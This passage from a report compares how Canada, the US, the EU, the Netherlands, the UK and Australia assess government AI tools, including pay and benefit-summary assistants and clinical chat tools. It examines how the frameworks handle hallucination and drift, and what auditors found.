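The filing covers an assistant that advises agents on acting cases more than 365 days old and makes no automated decisions. By June 2025, the department's plans had changed. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’* quoted Alex Benay, the department's associate deputy minister, as saying that machines would take the first pass at simpler cases and humans would review the results. Benay hoped AI would process another 160,000 cases over 15 months, through partial or full automation.

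The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report, describes the same target, in which the assistant would increase the capacity to process new, simple cases so that staff could concentrate on complex ones. It also lists compensation advisors' first use of the assistant as a milestone completed in summer 2024.

Both versions of the filing list the project phase as "design". The filing's record on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has a release date of April 2024 and a modification date of 5 March 2025, before Benay announced the new target. Moving from year-old acting cases to new cases of several kinds looks like a change of scope, which would call for an updated assessment.

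The Level II rules also did not require the human check on the assistant. The department chose to have an agent decide every case and could drop that arrangement, but it would then have to change its answer about partial automation, and the score might rise.

There is no sign that it has gone that far. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a hearing in May 2026, the department was still "looking at" AI to automate more of the processing. According to the notes, automation processed 25,000 of the 104,000 transactions in the month to 25 March, but they don't separate the AI from simpler scripts. They also give an average pay accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025, but that figure covers the whole payroll, so it can't replace the assistant's missing error rate.

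### The Compensation Virtual Assistant

In March 2026 the department published an assessment of a second tool, the Compensation Virtual Assistant, while preparing to put it into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), the public record of the filing, describes the assistant as a search tool that checks agents' questions against approved policies and "generates clear, structured summaries", with links to the original documents.

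A tool that answers questions with newly written summaries is probably a language model connected to a document search. The description leaves some doubt, because older software can also build a summary by copying the sentences that best match a query. This record's keywords also don't include "generative", which the 2024 notice about the pilot lists.

The difference affects which mistakes an agent should look for. A program that copies sentences can pick the wrong clause or leave out an exception, but the words it displays appear in the agreement. A language model can make the same mistakes and can also write a clause that isn't in the agreement. The links help an agent catch an invented clause, because an agent who follows one won't find the text. They help less with a missing exception, because the agent has no reason to look for it.

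### The Claim Summary Tool

Veterans Affairs Canada uses its Claim Summary Tool on first applications for two disability benefits. These applications can include many medical and service records, and the tool picks out the key details for the official who decides the claim. The Government of Canada dates the tool's assessment to 17 February 2026 and describes the output as a structured summary with links to the source documents. The department calls the tool "AI-enabled", which could mean that a language model writes the summaries or that the tool assembles them from extracts.

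Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* sets out a rule for using the summaries, which is more informative than anything in the pay assistant's filing. If the summary clearly supports a favourable decision, the official can approve the claim without a full manual review of the documents. If the official doesn't approve the claim based on the summary, an official must read the entire file before deciding.

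The department has not published a breakdown of the errors this rule catches. The following table is an inference from how the rule works.

| Error in the summary | Likely result | Full manual review | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out evidence for the claim | No approval on the summary | Required | Probably |
| Invents evidence against the claim | No approval on the summary | Required | Probably |
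| Invents evidence for the claim | Approval | Not required | Only if the official checks the source |
| Leaves out evidence against the claim | Approval | Not required | Probably not, since the summary has no link to the missing document |

The rule protects veterans from the worst result, a refusal caused by a faulty summary. Errors in a veteran's favour get through more easily, and the public pays for them. This seems a reasonable way to divide the risk when applicants are disabled and have been waiting for a decision. The rule also guards against hallucination, even if the department doesn't know how often the tool hallucinates.

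It has some gaps even for veterans. If the summary supports the claim but understates how serious an injury is, the official may approve too small an award and never see the report that would have justified more. An official who has read an unfavourable summary may read the full file expecting to refuse. The summary also becomes part of the veteran's official record, so an invented detail in an approved claim could mislead someone who reads the file years later. Veterans can request a copy, and their decision letters include a note that AI helped to process the application, but few people check the paperwork behind a decision in their favour.

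The rule also limits what the department can learn about errors in the summaries. Suppose officials approve 600 of 1,000 claims on the summary alone, read the other 400 files in full, and find that 20 of those 400 summaries left out something important. The department then has an error rate of 5% for those 400, but no error rate for the 600 approved claims, where errors in the applicant's favour will be concentrated. To measure that rate, it would have to read a random sample of the approved files in full.

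Veterans Affairs Canada says it successfully tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it. If officials decided the same files both ways, the comparison could reveal wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. The department doesn't say how many files it used or how often the decisions differed. Matching decisions also don't prove that the summaries were accurate, because a summary can contain a false statement that doesn't affect the decision. The department promises to keep monitoring and testing accuracy, but gives no schedule or threshold.

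### Filings for tools that predict and sort

Three other filings, all from the Government of Canada, cover systems that don't write advice. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers an Employment Insurance workload tool that identifies cases in which recalculating a benefit won't change it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to automate candidate evaluations* covers a recruitment pilot that analyses text. The third filing covers a tool that prioritizes benefit recalculations.

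| Filing | Raw impact score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay assistant, both versions | 54 | 46 | II |
| Candidate evaluation | 33 | 28 | I |
| Employment Insurance workload | 30 | 30 | I |
| Employment Insurance backlog | 27 | 27 | II |

The pay assistant has the highest score. It received four points for making assessments that require judgement and six for analysing text, audio and images, and both answers fit a language model. Most of its other points came from the data it uses, so the gap between its score and the others doesn't measure how much risk generated text adds.

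In the last two rows, a score of 27 led to a higher level than a score of 30, probably because the teams used different versions of the form. If the levels covered the same percentage bands then as they do now, a score of 27 could reach Level II only on a form with fewer than 108 possible points, and a score of 30 could stay at Level I only on a form with at least 120. So readers can't rank systems by their published scores without knowing which version each team used.

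Departments ticked "content generation" as a capability for both Employment Insurance tools and the pay assistant, but neither Employment Insurance filing describes a tool that writes anything. The teams evidently relied on the form's broad definition. A researcher who searched the filings for "content generation" to find the government's language models would also find benefit-sorting tools.

### What a filing is evidence of

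A filing is good evidence of what a department declared at the time. It records the system's purpose, the data it uses and the safeguards officials promised, so later investigators can hold them to those promises. It is weak evidence of how the system behaves. The pay team may have tested its assistant thoroughly and recorded the results elsewhere, since the form didn't require them. Veterans Affairs did test its tool, and said so in its answers to the public's questions.

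Deshaies, the official whose team helps departments with the questionnaire, acknowledged to the World Privacy Forum that the quality of assessments varies, but said it had improved over five years. Departments don't have to work with that team, and Deshaies suggested that those that do produce more robust assessments.

Peer review should supply some of what the pay assistant's filing lacks, such as the name of the model. The requirements attached to the filing include publishing the review or a plain-language summary of it.

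### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the Government of Canada published its first register of AI systems, which gives a wider view than a handful of filings. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a tool for transparency, planning and reducing duplication. The government calls this first version a "minimum viable product". Officials assembled it from existing sources such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests.

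In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa lists the fields in each entry, including the system's purpose, users, developer, status, capabilities, data sources and expected results. The list has no field for an impact level, a model version or a measured error rate. An official who wanted to record that an assistant hallucinates in 3% of its answers would have to include the figure in one of the descriptive fields.

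*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal organisations. The study counted the structured fields and coded the written descriptions using a framework for how algorithms, official procedures and human judgement interact. Government employees were the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production. The capabilities departments reported most often were language processing, language models and generative AI.

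Systems used by staff can still harm other people. Staff use the pay assistant and the Claim Summary Tool, but both affect how much money someone receives, and a false summary may harm someone other than the employee using the tool. The 86.3% figure therefore doesn't show that most of these systems pose little risk to the public.

Das and colleagues also examined how departments wrote about uncertainty. Some entries presented a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others emphasised accuracy and reliability, even for error-prone tasks such as verifying identity documents. A third group didn't mention risks or limitations at all, including entries for tools that summarise or classify documents. One exception was Science-GPT, whose developers worked with subject experts to limit hallucination. The paper doesn't count the entries in each group. One author did the initial coding and the others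 refined it in discussion, but they didn't calculate how often coders agreed. The paper is therefore better evidence that such omissions occur than of how common they are. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the register can't show how the systems perform.

Few entries in the register had a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier count by a research centre at Western University, which found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen. Neither finding is a compliance rate, because some of the tools may fall outside the directive or still be in development. Calculating one would require knowing which systems support administrative decisions, and the register has no field for that either.

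The register also has gaps. Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, although they say it might be listed under another name.

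## How other governments sort and assess language models

In Canada, a department fills in the questionnaire first, and the score determines the system's level. A US federal agency instead decides first whether a use of AI is "high-impact", and must write an impact assessment only if it is. That decision therefore matters more than anything in the assessment, and it depends on what officials do with the system's output.

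### The "principal basis" test

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, health or access to public services.

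The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, screening job applicants, and translating an interview that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who decides that a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse that decision at any time. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

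One advantage of this design over Canada's score is that a US agency can't move a benefits system into a lower class by earning points for consultation and audit trails. The list also requires an agency that wants fewer safeguards to explain why.

Language models in government usually summarise a file, extract facts from a form or draft a recommendation, and then a person decides. This makes the US test difficult to apply. Officials at Veterans Affairs Canada can approve a disability claim based on a summary alone, so the summary would very probably be a principal basis for those approvals under the test. Canada's pay assistant is harder to classify, because an agency could argue that the compensation agent's judgement is the principal basis for each decision, even if the agent accepts nearly every suggestion.

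Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB takes a broader view of risk, counting risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision and naming "inaccurate or misleading" outputs as a cause. But the extra requirements apply to a use that creates such risks only if it also passes the principal basis test.

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow" in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a report by the federal technology news site FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the site that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. Asking whether an output is part of the process would be a clearer test, but it would also cover a great many office chatbots,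 and agencies might respond with hundreds of hurried assessments.

Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's memorandum had already defined its riskiest class by whether the output was a principal basis for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the older reporting rule as wider, covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

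### What a high-impact use must have

OMB sets seven minimum practices. An agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment before using it. It must then monitor performance, train the people who operate the system, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and collect feedback from users and the public.

The testing requirement suits rented language models better than anything in Canada's directive. An agency without access to the underlying model must find another way to test it, such as sending it questions and observing the answers. Agencies will often be in this position, since Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies reported an origin. But like Canada's directive, the memorandum doesn't specify how many test questions to ask or what error rate is acceptable.

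The impact assessment is mostly prose. It must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the data and the model's capability, effects on privacy and civil rights, plans for reassessment, and costs. An agency reviewer who didn't help develop the system adds comments, and an official signs to accept the risk.

OMB's item on "the quality and appropriateness of the relevant data and model capability" comes closest to covering hallucination. An agency could report an error rate there, but OMB's description is mainly about the data and how it was prepared. Agencies are more likely to report one under the testing requirement.

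No item specifically covers sycophancy. Operators must receive training on how to interpret the output, which might include a warning about leading questions if the trainer knows to give one. No item covers wrongly learned goals, or goal misgeneralization, either. OMB's list of risk factors includes AI repurposed for an unintended context, but in goal misgeneralization the agency may be using the system as intended when conditions change. The duty to monitor for changes in "the context of use" is more useful, because a wrongly learned goal tends to become apparent when the context changes.

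OMB's rules on drift are much stronger. Agencies must monitor systems after deployment in a way that can detect changes to the system, its data or its surroundings. They must also plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes a change in performance that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A supplier's new model could easily qualify, and the monitoring requirement gives the agency a reason to look for the change. Langevin notes that the agency chooses how often and how deeply to reassess.

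These findings can end the use of a high-impact system, because an agency must stop using high-impact AI if it can't properly mitigate the risk. They can't move a system into the high-impact class, since the agency has already made that choice. The memorandum's minimum practices don't require this testing for other systems.

An agency can avoid the requirements in two ways, even for a high-impact use. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must report waivers to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of each.

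The United States publishes less of the result than Canada does. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine questions about safeguards that agencies must answer in the public inventory, but only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Most are multiple choice. A reader can learn whether an agency has tested a system but not what it found, and the inventory has no field for an error rate or a model version.

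### Where the language models ended up

In the 2025 US federal inventory, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's file. Another 110 were presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be, about one for every four classed as high-impact. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

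The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classed 2 of 447. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses. Differences in mission explain some of this, but the health department's count of two is hard to reconcile with a definition of high-impact that mentions human health.

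AI Analytics breaks the uses down by agency and topic instead of by type of model, so its totals don't show how many language models are in each class. Individual entries show that agencies have put language models in every class.

Government Executive (2026) reports that Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include summarising clinical data and running a call-centre voicebot. The department also classed its public website's chatbot as high-impact, according to Air Force Times. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés and classed the tool as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

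The same article covers ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that uses generative AI to help officers extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security presumed it to be high-impact, then decided it wasn't because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". But a misread address could send officers to the wrong house. The department's reasoning was about how the output is used, so an error rate would not have changed it.

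The health department made a similar decision about a Palantir system that extracts details about separated families from border officials' notices. It had classed the system as safety-impacting the year before. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* also describes a planned tool that would use generative AI for "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays from future nurses and other health workers. The department did not list the tool even as presumed high-impact.

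ICE uses a language model to summarise tips from the public so that staff can act faster on urgent ones. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* labels it "not high-impact", which leaves it outside the top class that includes another department's summaries of medical records. An analyst can still open the original tip, which may justify the distinction, but a summary that leaves out a threat could keep the analyst from opening it in time.

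General-purpose assistants are the least visible group. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports, as long as none is high-impact. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, reports Microsoft 365 Copilot only in this way. Veterans Affairs did not identify its staff chat tools as high-impact either, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG, 2026).

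More than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, an OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop. If an employee uses one to summarise a benefit file, an ordinary office tool may become part of a significant decision. As with Canada's in-house chatbot, nothing would prompt anyone to reconsider how the tool is classified.

Generative AI is also a fast-growing part of the inventory. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

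### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to make their high-impact uses comply with the minimum practices or end those uses. An agency could meet the deadline by testing a system or by reclassifying it as not high-impact.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on agencies' posted inventories and on questions sent to 28 agencies, some of which didn't reply. Veterans Affairs filled in all the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete.

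The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It reclassified them as not high-impact, so they no longer had to meet the requirements for high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Energy's new label may well be right, since a scientist who drafts emails with Copilot isn't making a decision about anyone's rights. But the label depends on what the Oak Ridge staff use Copilot for, which the inventory doesn't show.

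Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with one in use, and it applied to a document search tool at Los Alamos even though the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver, which they must report and justify each year, when reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes all the requirements.

Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories when the article appeared. Homeland Security's came in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had mostly filled in the missing safeguards, but some entries had become shorter:

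- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already published.
- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt it, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- The Transportation Security Administration deleted its entry for an assistant that sorted the public's queries and summarised their concerns.

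One change went in the other direction. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE also disclosed, in unusual detail, a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews that it had started using a year earlier.

Agencies were already reclassifying uses before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 kept their higher-risk label, 32 lost it, and eight gained it. In over half of the downgrades, the agency said the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Most labels were stable, which counts against the idea that agencies relabelled their systems wholesale to escape the rules.

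The safeguards themselves are harder to judge. In an analysis published less than two weeks after the deadline, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. In AI Analytics' tally of 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was complete for 45 and in progress for 82. They left the field blank for the other 318, but many of those systems weren't deployed yet, so agencies didn't have to fill it in.

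The definition of high-impact AI is still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible if a person actually evaluates each applicant. But if a language model summarises 200 applications and leaves a qualification out of one, the person may never learn that the applicant had it.

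### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by use. It lists high-risk purposes, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, but exempts a listed system if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify for the exemption if it only performs "a preparatory task". A supplier of a summarising tool could try to rely on this, much as US agencies rely on "principal basis". Systems that profile people are never exempt.

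Public bodies that use most kinds of listed high-risk system must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. They have to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

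The item in Article 27 on specific risks comes closest to covering hallucination. The public body must take account of the supplier's information about the system, and a separate article requires the supplier to declare the system's accuracy. This division is sensible because the supplier knows the model and the benefits office knows the claimants. But a general accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how the model handles one country's residence rules, and Article 27 doesn't require the office to run its own test.

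The human oversight item comes closest to covering sycophancy, and the description of the intended process comes closest to covering goal misgeneralization, but neither would prompt the body to test for these failures. To account for drift, the body must update the assessment if it considers that any listed element has changed. A new model version could change the risks without changing anything else on the list, so the body would have to notice the change in risk before it updated the assessment. Suppliers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale.

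Under the Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A benefits office that started using an ordinary chatbot to judge eligibility could become responsible for its accuracy. But the Article 27 assessment, like the US one, starts only after someone has recognised the use as high-risk, and its answers don't change the system's risk class.

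The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Assessments without a score

Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Dutch government's fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA). A team of officials, lawyers and technical staff discusses open questions about why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it uses, and how people will act on the output. The last part covers the rights at stake and whether any interference with them is proportionate.

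Unlike Canada's form, the 2021 version requires the team to consider how often and how badly the algorithm is wrong, and whether that accuracy is acceptable for the intended use. The wording suits predictive systems, since its examples are statistics such as false positives, but a team could answer with the share of summaries that contain an invented fact. The team could raise drift when answering the questions about testing and about evaluation in use. Sycophancy could come up when the team discusses the role of people in the decision, but only if someone on the team already knows about it.

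The answers do not place the algorithm in a tier. The team might change the system, abandon it, or record a poor error rate and carry on. Selbst prefers open questions like these, but they let a weak team write answers that avoid a problem.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard produces public records and is closer to a register than an assessment. It covers central government tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, and tools that interact directly with the public. The second criterion includes chatbots that make no decisions about anyone, which Canada's directive can leave out. One example is GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website.

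The British template has fields for the model's name, version, performance, maintenance and known risks. A completed record could supply much of what was missing from the Canadian pay department's filing. The version number also lets outsiders see that the model has changed, if the department keeps the record up to date. But a bad performance figure doesn't trigger any further safeguard, so readers have to notice it and object.

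Australia's federal AI impact assessment tool combines ratings with written answers. The government developed it from a 2024 pilot framework in which officials rate the likelihood and consequence of several kinds of harm. If every risk is low, they can stop there. Otherwise they continue to a full assessment with questions about testing, monitoring and readiness to switch the system off.

Unlike in Canada, how often a system hallucinates can affect how closely officials examine it, because the rating includes likelihood. But officials make the rating near the start, often before anyone has tested the model, so a team that has never seen it invent a regulation may rate the likelihood as low. The later questions on monitoring are relevant to drift, but officials answer them only for systems that go on to the full assessment. The framework has no question aimed at sycophancy or wrongly learned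 goals.

### Scores, presumptions and prose

A score is the hardest of these designs to dispute. A Canadian team that admits its system uses sensitive data gets the points assigned to that answer, even if it thinks they are unfair, and an outsider can check the total. However, someone must choose the questions and weights in advance.

A presumption takes less work and concentrates it on the most serious decisions. It also needs less revision as technology changes, because "deciding who gets benefits" means the same thing whatever software an agency uses. But it depends on the agency's judgement of whether the output plays a large enough role in the decision, and the agency saves itself work by answering no. Language models make this harder to judge because they often write the material that a person uses to decide.

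Written assessments include the best questions about accuracy but have the weakest consequences. They would be most useful as a supplement to one of the other designs, because an error rate in a Dutch assessment or a British record could show that a Canadian score or an American exception was wrong.

| Regime | What decides the class | Closest item to hallucination | Sycophancy | Goal misgeneralization | Drift | What the answers can change |
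|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Points from 65 questions | Severity of a wrong inclusion or omission | None; nearest is relevance of information | None; nearest is representative data | Learning in use; monitoring | The level, from I to IV |
| United States | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Model capability; pre-deployment testing | None; nearest is operator training | None; nearest is monitoring for a changed context | Monitoring for changes; reassessment after a significant modification | Whether a high-impact use may continue, but not its class |
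| European Union | A list of uses, with exemptions | Specific risks of harm, using the supplier's information | None; nearest is human oversight | None; nearest is the intended process | Update when a listed element changes | The safeguards, but not the class |
| Netherlands | No classes | How often and how badly the algorithm is wrong | None; nearest is the role of people | None; nearest is testing | Evaluation in use | The team's own decision to proceed |
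| United Kingdom | No classes | Model performance | None | None | Model version; maintenance | Nothing automatic |
| Australia | Officials' ratings of likelihood and consequence | Likelihood of harm; testing | None | None | Monitoring | Whether a full assessment follows |

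## What auditors found

US agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact, and outsiders rarely get to compare that decision with how staff use the software. In October 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an independent watchdog within the department, began a review that made this comparison. It covered two chat tools that clinicians were using for patient care and medical records.

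VA GPT is the department's own chat tool, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is a commercial one. Staff may use both with patients' health information. A clinician enters clinical text and a prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record. The department had not classed either tool as high-impact, so the federal requirements for testing and impact assessment didn't apply.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) is based on interviews with leaders, policies, messages, minutes and a search of a database of safety reports. The inspectors worked until February 2026 and didn't test either tool. For error rates they relied on a published study of AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment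 if left uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.5%, but only 17% of them were major. Those rates may not hold for VA GPT, because errors depend on the model and on how the clinician words the prompt.

The department could not measure how much clinical work staff did with the tools. The best evidence came from an app in which staff shared their prompts. The inspectors classified 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. People who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic than the average user, so the count is good evidence of how some clinicians used the tools, but not of how many did.

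### Why the chat tools stayed outside the high-impact class

The department had classed another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so it had to meet the federal minimum practices. The scribe, which was still a pilot, listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. A clinician could get much the same note by pasting a transcript of the appointment into VA GPT, which didn't have to meet any of those practices.

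The scribe has one obvious use, so officials could classify it when they acquired it. A chat tool has no particular use when it is acquired, so officials are likely to classify it as office software. The clinical use begins later, when a doctor or nurse writes a prompt. As with Canada's in-house chatbot, nothing at that point leads anyone to reconsider the tool's class. The department also didn't evaluate the prompts that staff shared.

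The federal definition applies to individual uses of AI, so the department could have classed note-writing with VA GPT as high-impact without doing the same for email drafting. Instead, it classified the product as a whole.

VA leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. One leader said the federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of part of the White House memorandum on AI, which directed agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. Reviewing every prompt centrally would also take a lot of work, since one internal discussion site for VA GPT had nearly 11,000 active users in 90 days.

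The inspectors rejected the comparison with search engines because a chat tool writes new text instead of linking to existing pages. Clinicians who follow a link can see who wrote the page and when, but to check a drafted note they have to compare it with the appointment itself, and they may have asked for the draft to avoid that work.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They said this use wasn't high-impact because the output wasn't the principal basis for their decisions. Even so, they took two precautions that the department had not required of its clinicians. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the source documents.

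### Missing patient-safety monitoring

The inspectors published their most urgent finding before finishing the review, in a short memorandum issued on 15 January, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the department's health service, had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. An informal partnership between two small teams was running the work, and the teams hadn't coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the chat tools.

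VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI. If a false statement in an AI-drafted note led to a wrong dose, a safety manager might record a medication error without learning where the statement came from.

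Medical records had no label for AI-written text, so the department couldn't find the affected notes either. The patient safety centre had anticipated part of this problem. In 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the two bodies reached no decision.

The missing labels also make drift hard to detect. During the review neither tool could search the web, so both relied on out-of-date knowledge. VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could search. This may have made its answers more current or introduced errors from unreliable pages. To find out, the department would need to compare notes from before and after the change, but it could not tell which notes the tool had helped to write.

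### The recommendations and the department's reply

The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs the health service:

- define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools
- add AI risks to existing patient-safety monitoring and train staff to report incidents

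The under secretary agreed with the second and third recommendations and "in principle" with the first. The department promised guidance that would cover performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring and penalties for misuse. It aims to carry out all three recommendations by April 2027, and the VA Office of Inspector General lists them all as open. The department had already acted on the January memorandum by giving the patient safety centre a place on an AI subcommittee and starting work on an AI category for incident reports.

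In its reply, the department included most of the safeguards for high-impact AI but did not commit to classifying the chat tools as high-impact. Patients might be just as well protected without that label, since a performance test is useful either way. But the federal duty to stop using a system with unmanaged risks covers only high-impact AI, so it won't force the department to withdraw the tools if the April 2027 date slips.

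### Systems without a risk assessment

VA had at least made a decision about its chat tools. Dutch government organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the AI systems they reported to the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance. The court questioned 70 organisations, and its report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (October 2024), covers 433 systems that they were using, were testing or had stopped using.

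For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations also didn't know whether expectations were being met, in some cases because they had never set any goals. The organisations reported these figures themselves, and officials have little reason to invent failings, so the true figures are unlikely to be much better.

Most of the systems had a "minimal risk" label. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that organisations assess their own systems and have an incentive to choose this label because it brings fewer requirements. In a presentation of the findings, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that had classed simple AI and AI without external effects as "minimal", and advanced image and text processing as "limited". It expected to reclassify some systems once it did the work properly. A language model could have received either label without anyone measuring how often it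 was wrong. The court's totals cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how many of the unassessed systems were language models.

In Australia, the Queensland government has its own language-model chat assistant, QChat. Government staff held 383,000 conversations with it between February 2024 and June 2025, including 72,000 in the transport department. State policy has required a structured risk assessment for each AI system since September 2024. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that a year later the transport department had not done one for QChat or set up monitoring of how staff used it.

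The department had started using QChat before the policy existed, and the state's guidance didn't say whether officials should assess older systems. It recommended using the risk questionnaire throughout a system's life but didn't say when or how often. A team could reasonably conclude that one assessment was enough, even if the model later changed. The auditors recommended clearer timing, and the department responsible for the policy agreed. It also planned to make the questionnaire or a lighter version of it mandatory, according to its reply to the Queensland Audit Office. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that the transport department intended to start using the questionnaire by the end of 2025.

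The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that total AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282 over the same period, as described earlier, so their share of the total grew from about 6% to 25%. But GAO took these counts from the agencies' own inventories, which can't include uses that nobody reported. In a separate statement on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO said the department had not yet carried out a recommendation to update its inventory.

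Staff may also use tools that their government never approved. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined web traffic for the province's public service from April to August 2025 and published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI site, made up 6% of use, and other popular generative AI sites made up the rest. Even a thorough assessment of Copilot Chat would have covered only a small part of staff's generative AI use. The ministry in charge has since blocked high-risk AI sites and reports about 23,000 monthly users of the approved tool.

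### Ontario's AI scribes

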